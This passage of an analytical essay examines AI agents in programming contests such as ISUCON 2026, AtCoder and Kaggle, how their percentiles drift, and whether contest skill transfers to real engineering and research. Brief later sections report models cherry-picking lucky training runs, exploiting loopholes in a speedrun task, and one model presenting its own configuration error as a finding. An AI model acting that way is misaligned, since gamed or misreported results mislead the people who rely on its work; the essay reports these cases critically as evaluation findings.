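- The stored photos and history were too large to fit in memory.

The writers put much of the necessary information in logs, settings and data because an agent could quickly solve a problem whose source code revealed everything. They also left out the contest's most familiar flaw, querying the database once for each item instead of once for the whole list. Agents fix it almost instantly, and with the delay between regions it would have ruined the starting score.

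The contest had 856 registered teams with 1,596 members, and 662 teams completed at least one benchmark run. The organizers received 118 questions about the rules, and agents had apparently written some of these and sent them unedited. One team sent three questions in about eight minutes, all with the same kind of introduction.

### What the leading teams did

| Entry | Final score | Share of the runner-up's score |
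|---|---|---|
| Second place | 475,546 | 100% |
| Third place | 464,395 | 98% |
| 36th place | 211,213 | 44% |
| The service as supplied | 3,628 | 0.8% |

The top scores were close, but scores fell steeply below them. A team in the top 5.4% of those that completed a run had less than half the runner-up's points.

The winner was kawasy, a former chief technology officer of Wantedly. *ISUCON2026をClaude Codeが優勝したらしい* (laiso, 2026) summarizes the entry and links to kawasy's own article and podcast interview. kawasy spent more than three months trying different tools on old ISUCON problems, writing new practice problems and designing ways to evaluate the agent's work. The final scaffold combined standard Claude Code with instructions prepared for each stage, a custom loop that kept the agent working, and a second agent that audited the results. On the day of the contest, it ran for eight hours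 without stopping or receiving help.

The agent removed the database and kept the data in files and in memory. One server ordered all changes, and every server applied them in that order. The agent also calculated image signatures in advance. laiso considers these fairly classic solutions and thinks the months of testing mattered more than the unattended run.

The second-place team supervised its agents lightly. ichyo (2026), in *ISUCON2026 準優勝 参加記*, reports that one Claude Code agent read the original program and wrote a specification of about 1,000 lines. Another agent designed a new program from the specification and the contest manual, without seeing the original code, so that its deliberately bad design wouldn't influence the new one. ichyo mostly watched and occasionally asked questions, such as why one server was idle, and some of these questions led to the next improvement.

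The team's score then stalled at around 300,000. In mid-afternoon, ichyo discarded the day's analysis, had the agents start again from the logs and measurements, and added OpenAI's Codex. Most of the points turned out to come from users who repeatedly logged in, viewed photos and logged out. Making logins faster helped raise the score from 323,454 to 466,166 in about an hour.

A two-person student team came 36th. pirosiki (2026) reports in *ISUCON2026に参加して学生2位でした* that neither member read or wrote code. They had prepared tools for the wrong database system, and their agent adapted them during the contest. But they chose to keep reading data from the database, whereas the top two teams moved it into memory.

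These accounts support the organizers' view that large design decisions would still separate the teams. They don't show that people have to make those decisions during the contest, since kawasy's agent made them on its own. They also don't show what Claude Code would have scored without an experienced engineer's preparation.

Luck also affected the order. Only a team's last benchmark run counted, and the runner-up's last six scores had a standard deviation of about 11,000 points, the same as its lead over third place. Its score one run earlier would have put it fourth. The top two teams both followed a rule of stopping when a score exceeded what they could expect from continuing. If scores follow a normal distribution, the threshold with one run left is the average score, and with two left it is 0.4 standard deviations higher.

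### The rules at AtCoder and Kaggle

AtCoder has moved in the opposite direction from ISUCON and has banned almost all use of generative AI in short contests since 29 August 2026. Its earlier rules were looser, but they also prohibited automated trial and error, so a loop like kawasy's would have broken them.

A contestant's rating can therefore combine results achieved with AI before the change and without it afterwards. The rating also combines results from short contests with results from long ones, which the August notice does not cover. Someone with a rating of 2000 at the end of 2026 may not have shown that level of skill without AI.

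Kaggle's limits on team size and daily submissions don't restrict how much work an agent does for a team. In *I Stopped Coding for 11 Weeks*, darragh describes an early 2026 competition to translate Akkadian cuneiform tablets into English. darragh used Claude Code as the only development tool, and a teammate, Raja Biswas, used it too. They came third out of 3,000. Of the 277,000 messages exchanged over the eleven weeks, the agent sent 267,000.

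The number of messages is a poor measure of who deserves the credit. darragh used 10,000 messages to set the agent's workflows, constraints and quality checks, while at ISUCON a single question about an idle server led to an improvement.

### Who uses AI, and how much it helps

There is little data on AI use in contests. Some comes from a different kind of contest, the 2026 Global Cyber Skills Benchmark, where teams solve computer-security challenges. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams used AI agents, while the teams that most needed help generally did not.

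Those 17 teams might have finished in the top 25 even without agents. Hack The Box, which ran the event, observed that AI appeared most often alongside some of the strongest practitioners. A fair estimate of the agents' effect would require earlier results for the same teams, or assigning agents to teams at random.

Researchers could use AtCoder's new rule as a partial test by checking whether people who regularly used AI in short contests before 29 August saw their performances fall afterwards, compared with people who had never used it. The average performance of the whole field wouldn't show the effect of losing AI, because performance depends on rank and would stay the same if everybody lost an equally useful assistant. Raw scores wouldn't help either, since every contest has a new problem.

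### How an unchanged AI entry falls in percentile

Suppose ten people enter a contest, and an AI system scores 92. Five of the people then adopt an assistant that adds 15 points to their scores. The AI system and the problem stay the same.

| Person | Nobody assisted | Strongest five assisted | Every second person assisted | Weakest five assisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 110 | 95 | 95 |
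| B | 90 | 105 | 105 | 90 |
| C | 85 | 100 | 85 | 85 |
| D | 80 | 95 | 95 | 80 |
| E | 75 | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| F | 70 | 70 | 85 | 85 |
| G | 65 | 65 | 65 | 80 |
| H | 60 | 60 | 75 | 75 |
| I | 55 | 55 | 55 | 70 |
| J | 50 | 50 | 65 | 65 |
| **People the AI beats** | **90%** | **60%** | **70%** | **90%** |

Half the field has an assistant in each of the last three columns, but the AI's percentile varies from 60% to 90%. Its position depends on how many people assistants lift above its score, so a strong AI entry drops furthest when strong people adopt them. The security competition suggests that this is the most realistic case.

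The label "better than 90% of contestants" thus needs a date and a description of the contestants' tools. In the first column, it means the AI beats 90% of people working alone, while in the last column the share is the same but half of the people had help.

Readers can also lose the ability to compare the AI with people working alone. If the leaderboard doesn't show who had an assistant, a reader who sees 60% can't tell whether the AI is mediocre or the field has improved. Showing who had one wouldn't fully solve this, because the people who go without may be weaker than the field used to be. In the second column, the AI beats all five unassisted people, but it would be wrong to conclude that it beats everybody who works alone.

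### How ratings drift

AtCoder's performance equation shows the same effect on a rating scale. Suppose everyone in a large field has an internal rating of 1600, and half of them adopt an assistant that adds 400 points to their ratings. Someone with a 400-point lead wins six times out of seven, so an unassisted person can expect to finish behind 6/7 of the assisted people and half of the others, or 68% of the field, up from 50% before the change.

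While the equation still uses the old ratings, that rank gives a performance of about 1433, and a typical assisted person gets 1767. As the internal ratings adjust over later contests, the two groups move toward 1400 and 1800. The average stays at 1600, even though the field as a whole has become better at the problems.

An unchanged AI system that used to perform at 1600 would also drop to 1433 and then to about 1400. If everyone adopted the assistant, the people would still average 1600 and the unchanged system would fall to 1200. So if a live AI entry in such a field gets the same performance value as last year, it has improved as much as the people have.

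Published heuristic ratings would change differently, because AtCoder's formula gives the most weight to a person's best results. People who used AI would quickly gain rating from new high performances, but people who didn't would lose rating only as their good results aged. The average published rating could therefore rise for a time even though average performance did not.

One way to measure the drift would be to enter the same AI system in successive contests, with the same model, scaffold and budget. If its performance fell steadily, the field would probably be improving. This test would take many contests, because AI systems' results vary a lot between problems. It would also need a model that its developer won't alter or withdraw.

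### Ways to keep a human reference

Researchers can keep the human reference fixed by using leaderboards from before AI agents became common, as ALE-Bench and MLE-bench do. This requires few resources, and a percentile from such a leaderboard keeps its meaning as people's tools change. But fixed leaderboards become less useful over time, because late entrants may know the solutions and have newer tools, and the strongest systems eventually score above the best human results. whywaita writes that many people who practiced on old ISUCON problems reported quickly beating the original winning scores with agents. First place on those leaderboards therefore no longer distinguishes strong agents from one another.

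Choosing the date at which to freeze the human leaderboard is also hard. The previous ISUCON took place in December 2024, shortly before the release of Claude Code and Codex's command-line tool, but it did not restrict AI either. Leaderboards from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are a safer record of people working without AI, but the solutions to those contests are more likely to be in models' training data.

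Organizers can instead run separate divisions, if they can define and enforce them. A programming contest at the machine-learning conference MLSys 2026 had separate categories for full agents and agent-assisted entries. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the SyFI team came first in a full-agent category and second in the matching assisted one. No person wrote or edited any of the submitted code in either entry, so the second-place result does not measure how well people program, even with agents' help.

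A division that bans AI, like the one AtCoder's short contests now have, gives a clearer reference. Entrants who break the ban distort the top of the ranking more than the middle. If 20 of 1,000 entrants secretly used strong agents, they could take the first 20 places, but they would push an average contestant down by at most 20 places, or two percentage points. This could undermine a claim that an AI system ranks in the top 1%, but not a claim that it beats the median person.

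On-site supervision makes cheating harder but limits how many people can compete. ISUCON's venue in Osaka had room for about 20 teams, roughly one in fifty of the teams the organizers expected. Percentiles are also less precise when fewer people compete. If an AI system would beat 90% of all potential contestants, the share it beats in a random sample of them has a standard error of 1 percentage point with 900 people, 3 points with 100 and 9 points with 12.

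Existing on-site finals, such as the World Tour Finals, also invite only the best contestants. A supervised contest for 100 randomly chosen AtCoder regulars would show how an AI system compares with ordinary contestants. The organizers would have to pay for travel and space, and repeat the event with new problems.

Researchers could also report AI-assisted people as a separate baseline. This suits contests like ISUCON, where it is useful to know how much a person adds to an agent. Each team would state which models it used, how much it spent, how long it prepared and what its members did during the contest. Researchers could then give a new AI system separate percentiles among people working alone, people with AI assistants and unattended agents.

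Such a baseline has two drawbacks: it goes out of date with every major model release, and it relies on teams to describe their own work accurately. Some entries are also hard to categorize. kawasy's entry belongs with the unattended agents if only the eight hours count, but with the assisted people if the three months of preparation count too. The same ambiguity applies to Sakana AI's ALE-Agent, which also ran on a scaffold that people had spent months improving. Sakana AI presented its win as a victory for an AI agent, whereas kawasy's win is listed on the leaderboard as an ordinary team's.

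## What a high placement says about engineering skill

Contest problems resemble paid engineering work, such as planning delivery routes or building software that reads hospital scans. If an AI system that places high in contests can also do that work, a leaderboard is a quick way to judge what the system could do for an employer or research laboratory. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports this inference from placement to skill for some narrow tasks that can be scored quickly and reliably. It supports the inference much less in specialized fields, or where someone must first decide what a good result would be.

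### The case for transfer

Imajuku and colleagues cite industrial problems such as package delivery, crew scheduling, factory production and power grid balancing as motivation for ALE-Bench. Companies also host some of AtCoder's contests. For example, Algo Artis hosted AHC058, which Sakana AI's agent won.

Chan and colleagues make a similar case for MLE-bench, whose competitions offered almost $2 million in prizes. One was about how mRNA vaccines for COVID-19 degrade. To do well, an agent has to prepare large datasets, manage long training runs and debug models that perform poorly, as engineers do at work.

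Some systems with strong contest results have also produced useful engineering. TTT-Discover, whose program narrowly beat the human winner of AHC039, rewrote a GPU program used in AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the new version improved on the best human ones by more than 15%. The expert engineers who set the task called it "legit" and said it used much the same strategy as the best people but executed it better.

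A model comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 won the 2026 AtCoder World Tour Finals. GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later stages of another model's training, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model*, and OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks. However, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that OpenAI's 81-page safety and performance report on the models doesn't mention this work.

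The evidence from human contestants' careers is anecdotal, so it doesn't show how often good contestants become good engineers. Przemysław Dębiak, who won the 2025 World Tour Finals, had helped OpenAI build its *Dota 2* system, and kawasy, who won ISUCON 2026, had been a chief technology officer. Even if contest skill and engineering skill were strongly linked in people, the link might not hold for AI systems. A person who can win a contest can usually also ask a client sensible questions, but a system developed for contests may never have needed that ability.

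### MLE-bench in safety frameworks

Chan and colleagues also suggest using MLE-bench to measure model autonomy in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and similar abilities in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks. Errors could be more serious in this use. The frameworks describe how each company will respond if its models gain dangerous abilities, such as doing AI research without people. Models with that ability might improve faster than anyone could make them safe.

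The MLE-bench paper argues that a model able to solve a large fraction of the benchmark could probably carry out many open-ended machine-learning tasks. The best medal rates have since risen from 17% to above 60%, so this prediction can now be tested.

A safety framework can use contest results even if contest skill doesn't guarantee research skill. If research requires everything a Kaggle competition requires and more, a model that fails at Kaggle is unlikely to automate research, so a low score is reassuring. A high score would be a reason to run harder tests.

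### What a contest decides in advance

Chan and colleagues also make the main argument against assuming that contest skill transfers to real AI research. The competitions they selected have clear problem statements, clean and well-documented data, and a clear metric. They write that real AI research may not even have a clear problem statement, and that finding the right data and metric is part of the work.

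The organizer of AtCoder's courier problem, AHC006, left out traffic and late orders and chose a scoring formula that favors uneven routes. A real delivery company might prefer consistent routes, and an engineer there would have to notice the difference and ask about it. A contestant who questioned the formula would only lose time.

### Medical-imaging challenges

*ReX-MLE* (Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar, 2025) tests contest agents in a specialized field, medical imaging. Its 20 challenges come from ten competitions and include outlining stroke damage on MRI scans, finding abnormal teeth on X-rays and improving ultrasound pictures.

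The tests used three scaffolds that also have MLE-bench results, AIDE, ML-Master and R&D-Agent, with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the language model. Each agent had 24 hours per challenge, Nvidia H100 GPUs, and a script for scoring its own validation results. It had to do everything from preparing the scans to producing the final prediction files.

| Agent | Average percentile | Challenges with a percentile of 0 or no valid entry |
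|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | 12.15% | 11 of 20 |
| AIDE | 9.05% | 11 of 20 |
| ML-Master | 4.53% | 13 of 20 |

On MLE-bench, R&D-Agent with GPT-5 had won medals in 35.1% of its attempts, in half the time. But the two results are closer than they look, because Kenia and colleagues included at most the ten best human scores in each field. A percentile of 0 therefore means that an agent lost to all of the leaders, and the person who came eleventh would also have received 0.

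The raw scores show that most of the programs were nevertheless very poor. The main metric on the stroke task is the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the predicted area and the true one, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (a perfect match). The best person scored 0.79 and the best agent 0.04. On two tasks about outlining tissue in microscope images, no agent scored above 0.00.

The agents came closest to people in rating the quality of CT scans, where R&D-Agent scored 2.66 against the best person's 2.74. This was the only challenge that didn't require separate prediction files, so some of the failures on the other challenges may come from trouble handling files rather than trouble understanding images.

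Kenia and colleagues attribute the agents' shortcomings to gaps in medical knowledge and engineering. The agents often overlooked nnU-Net, a widely used tool for outlining structures in medical scans, and struggled with three-dimensional data and very large images. They typically used only 10–20% of the GPU's memory and ran one experiment at a time, whereas an experienced person would run several.

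### A spacecraft-trajectory competition

In the Global Trajectory Optimisation Competition (GTOC), teams of aerospace engineers and mathematicians get about four weeks to plan a space mission. In the 2023 edition, GTOC 12, the mission was to mine asteroids between 2035 and 2050. Teams chose targets from 60,000 asteroids and planned routes for a fleet of ships. Their score was based on the mass the ships brought back.

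A good plan depends on noticing how the rules interact. Mining equipment left on an asteroid collects 10 kg a year, so one asteroid can yield at most 150 kg in 15 years. The number of ships a team may use is limited to

N ≤ min(100, 2 × e^(0.004 × M)),

where M is the average mass in kilograms that each ship brings back. A fleet of 100 ships therefore needs an average of about 978 kg per ship. If the equipment works for ten years on each asteroid, a ship has to serve about ten of them. It should drop off equipment early, leave, and come back late to collect the material.

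del Campo, Cuervo and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?*, judged plans and working solutions separately. For the plans, experts who had studied the competition wrote a 26-point checklist, with items such as early drop-off and late collection. Each model wrote 100 plans, and Gemini 2.5 Pro marked them.

| Model | Average plan score, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 9.30 |
| o1 | 5.46 |
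| GPT-5 | 13.54 |
| o3 | 15.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 21.15 |

An adapted version of AIDE wrote programs and received error messages from the competition's official validator. None of its attempts produced a valid solution, so it scored no points.

Many of the errors were basic. Programs mixed kilometers with meters or days with seconds, and some added an empty line to the end of the solution file, which crashed the validator. When a route calculation failed because of a unit error, the model often widened the range of launch dates instead of printing the values to find the cause.

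del Campo and colleagues conclude that the models had the right ideas and failed only at implementation. The evidence for the failed implementation is strong, because the validator checks the physics. The evidence for good ideas is weaker. A plan can earn points for mentioning a suitable method without showing that the method would work, and judges disagreed about how good the plans were. In a smaller test, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave o3's plans an average of 19.6, while GPT-5 gave the same plans 13.2. The debugging experiments also used only Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they don't show whether Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best planner, would have done better.

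### Inventing a training method

By 2026, agents had become much better at running experiments, so researchers could test them on less clearly defined work. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a way to improve a language model after its initial training. Epoch AI compared their methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access.

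Fable 5 made no real improvement over the starting method. Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain by a generous count, but its method made training much slower. Its gain was 15% of SDPO's when adjusted for training time and without the parts that Epoch AI ruled out, and even that seems to have come from copying earlier methods.

Both models also repeated almost identical training runs and kept the luckiest results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model it was training). Selecting results this way inflates the reported score, as test-set feedback does on MLE-bench. An employer would have to check every result before using it.

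Both models do much better on well-defined optimization problems. A model comparable to GPT-5.6 won the World Tour Finals, and *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 achieved a state-of-the-art result in training a small image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. As the title indicates, Fable 5 also exploited loopholes in the task. Speeding up a short training run resembles an AtCoder contest more than inventing a new method does, because each change quickly produces a score.

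### Unpublished research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested an agent without giving it a metric. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personalities that language models can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model for tables normally handles. The agent tried to answer each question and write a paper, and one of the original paper's authors reviewed the result like a conference submission.

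In the main runs, Claude Opus 4.8 worked in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits and internet access. The reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering themselves. They fixed broken GPU environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced finished documents. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. This part of the result supports the view that contest skills carry over to real work.

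The agents' failures were in judgment. They began with reasonable ideas, similar to the original researchers', but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The agent working on personalities had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious weaknesses in the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying a new approach.

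The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own methods. But AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, and the agents' own review tool never accepted a draft. The high standard is a more important limitation, because many competent engineers could not write a NeurIPS paper in six days. The result is evidence against Chan and colleagues' prediction if "open-ended ML tasks" means original research, but it provides little evidence about more routine projects.

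### Epoch AI's staff tasks

Epoch AI has also tested models on its own employees' work, such as designing graphics and planning research. The October test used six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements for a human employee. Models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgment.

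In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the tested models' output length limit too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. An AtCoder contestant who made a similar mistake would probably see a low score and look for the cause, but nothing in this task indicated that the result was wrong.

The average slightly understates what models can do, because Epoch AI removed a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it reliably. Epoch AI now partly automates that task, which is direct evidence that models can take over a well-defined piece of real work.

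*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported in November that none of six newer models met the employee standard. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are about level at the top of Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark scores can therefore differ greatly in the quality of their work.

### Explaining the gap

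To test whether a lack of domain knowledge caused the medical failures, Kenia and colleagues gave the three agents the winners' reports on their methods from ten medical competitions in MLE-bench. Of the 30 scores, nine improved, 16 got worse and five stayed the same. Some of these changes may be luck, but not knowing the winning method is very unlikely to have been the main obstacle.

Epoch AI's test supports the same conclusion. The SDPO paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, but neither model matched its results. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and stopped after several failed experiments. Agents may still lack knowledge that experts rarely write down, such as how to tell that a scan has loaded incorrectly.

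Short time limits explain little of the gap. Kenia and colleagues repeated four challenges with 72 hours instead of 24:

| Agent | Average percentile, 24 hours | Average percentile, 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 16.5% | 6.3% |
| ML-Master | 0% | 14.5% |
| R&D-Agent | 25.0% | 33.3% |

Two agents improved and one got worse, but four challenges are too few for a precise estimate. More time helps only if an agent uses it to try something different, and in Kirgis and colleagues' main runs, both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

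Weak models and scaffolds probably explain more of the ReX-MLE result than Kenia and colleagues suggest. On the stroke task, ML-Master's Dice score rose from 0.00 (no overlap) with GPT-5 to 0.46 with Gemini 3 Pro and 0.65 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Kenia and colleagues call the choice of model a secondary factor, partly because 0.65 still reached only the 25th percentile. But that percentile compares the agent only with the leading human competitors, and the increase in score is large. The models are also now about a year old.

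A different scaffold helped less with open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues reran the question about changing data, this time using GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The agent found a real dataset, an improvement on the first run, but again ran experiments that were too small and produced nothing original. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving too little to test its best idea properly. A fault in OpenClaw is therefore an unlikely explanation for the weak results, though this was a single run on one question.

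The remaining explanation is that optimizing a given score and choosing what to optimize are different skills. This can't explain the failures on ReX-MLE, GTOC 12 or Epoch AI's training task, where the agents had a score to improve. It fits Kirgis and colleagues' results and Epoch AI's staff tasks much better, because agents there could do most of the technical work but misjudged which results mattered. However, research papers lack a metric and also differ from contests in difficulty and length, so neither study isolates the effect of having to choose a metric.

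### A study that could separate the explanations

ReX-MLE comes closest to a suitable design because Kenia and colleagues varied knowledge, time and the language model separately. They did not vary whether the agent received a metric, and they did not test people under the same conditions.

A better study would give AI agents and experienced engineers the same new problems in two forms. One would be a normal contest problem with clean data and a scoring formula. The other would contain only the client's original request and raw data, so entrants would have to decide for themselves what to measure. People who know the client's needs would then rate every finished program from 0 to 100, without knowing who had made it. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

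| Entrant | With a formula | With only the request | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| Engineers | 75 | 65 | 10 |

The engineers' drop shows how much harder the second form is for everyone. The agents lose 25 points more than the engineers do, which would be evidence that they are especially weak at deciding what to optimize. If both groups lost 10 points, there would be no sign of such a weakness.

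Researchers could then repeat the second form, changing one thing at a time. If an expert's notes restored most of the agents' lost points, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If tripling the hours or changing the scaffold restored them, the original setup would have been too restrictive. The engineers would need the same notes or extra hours, because those might help them just as much.

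The study could be fairly small. Suppose the drop varies between problems with a standard deviation of 20 points in each group. With 20 problems, the difference between the groups' average drops would have a standard error of √(20² + 20²) / √20, or about 6 points, so a 25-point difference would be clear. Company-hosted AtCoder contests could be a good source of problems if the hosts kept the business requests the problems were based on.
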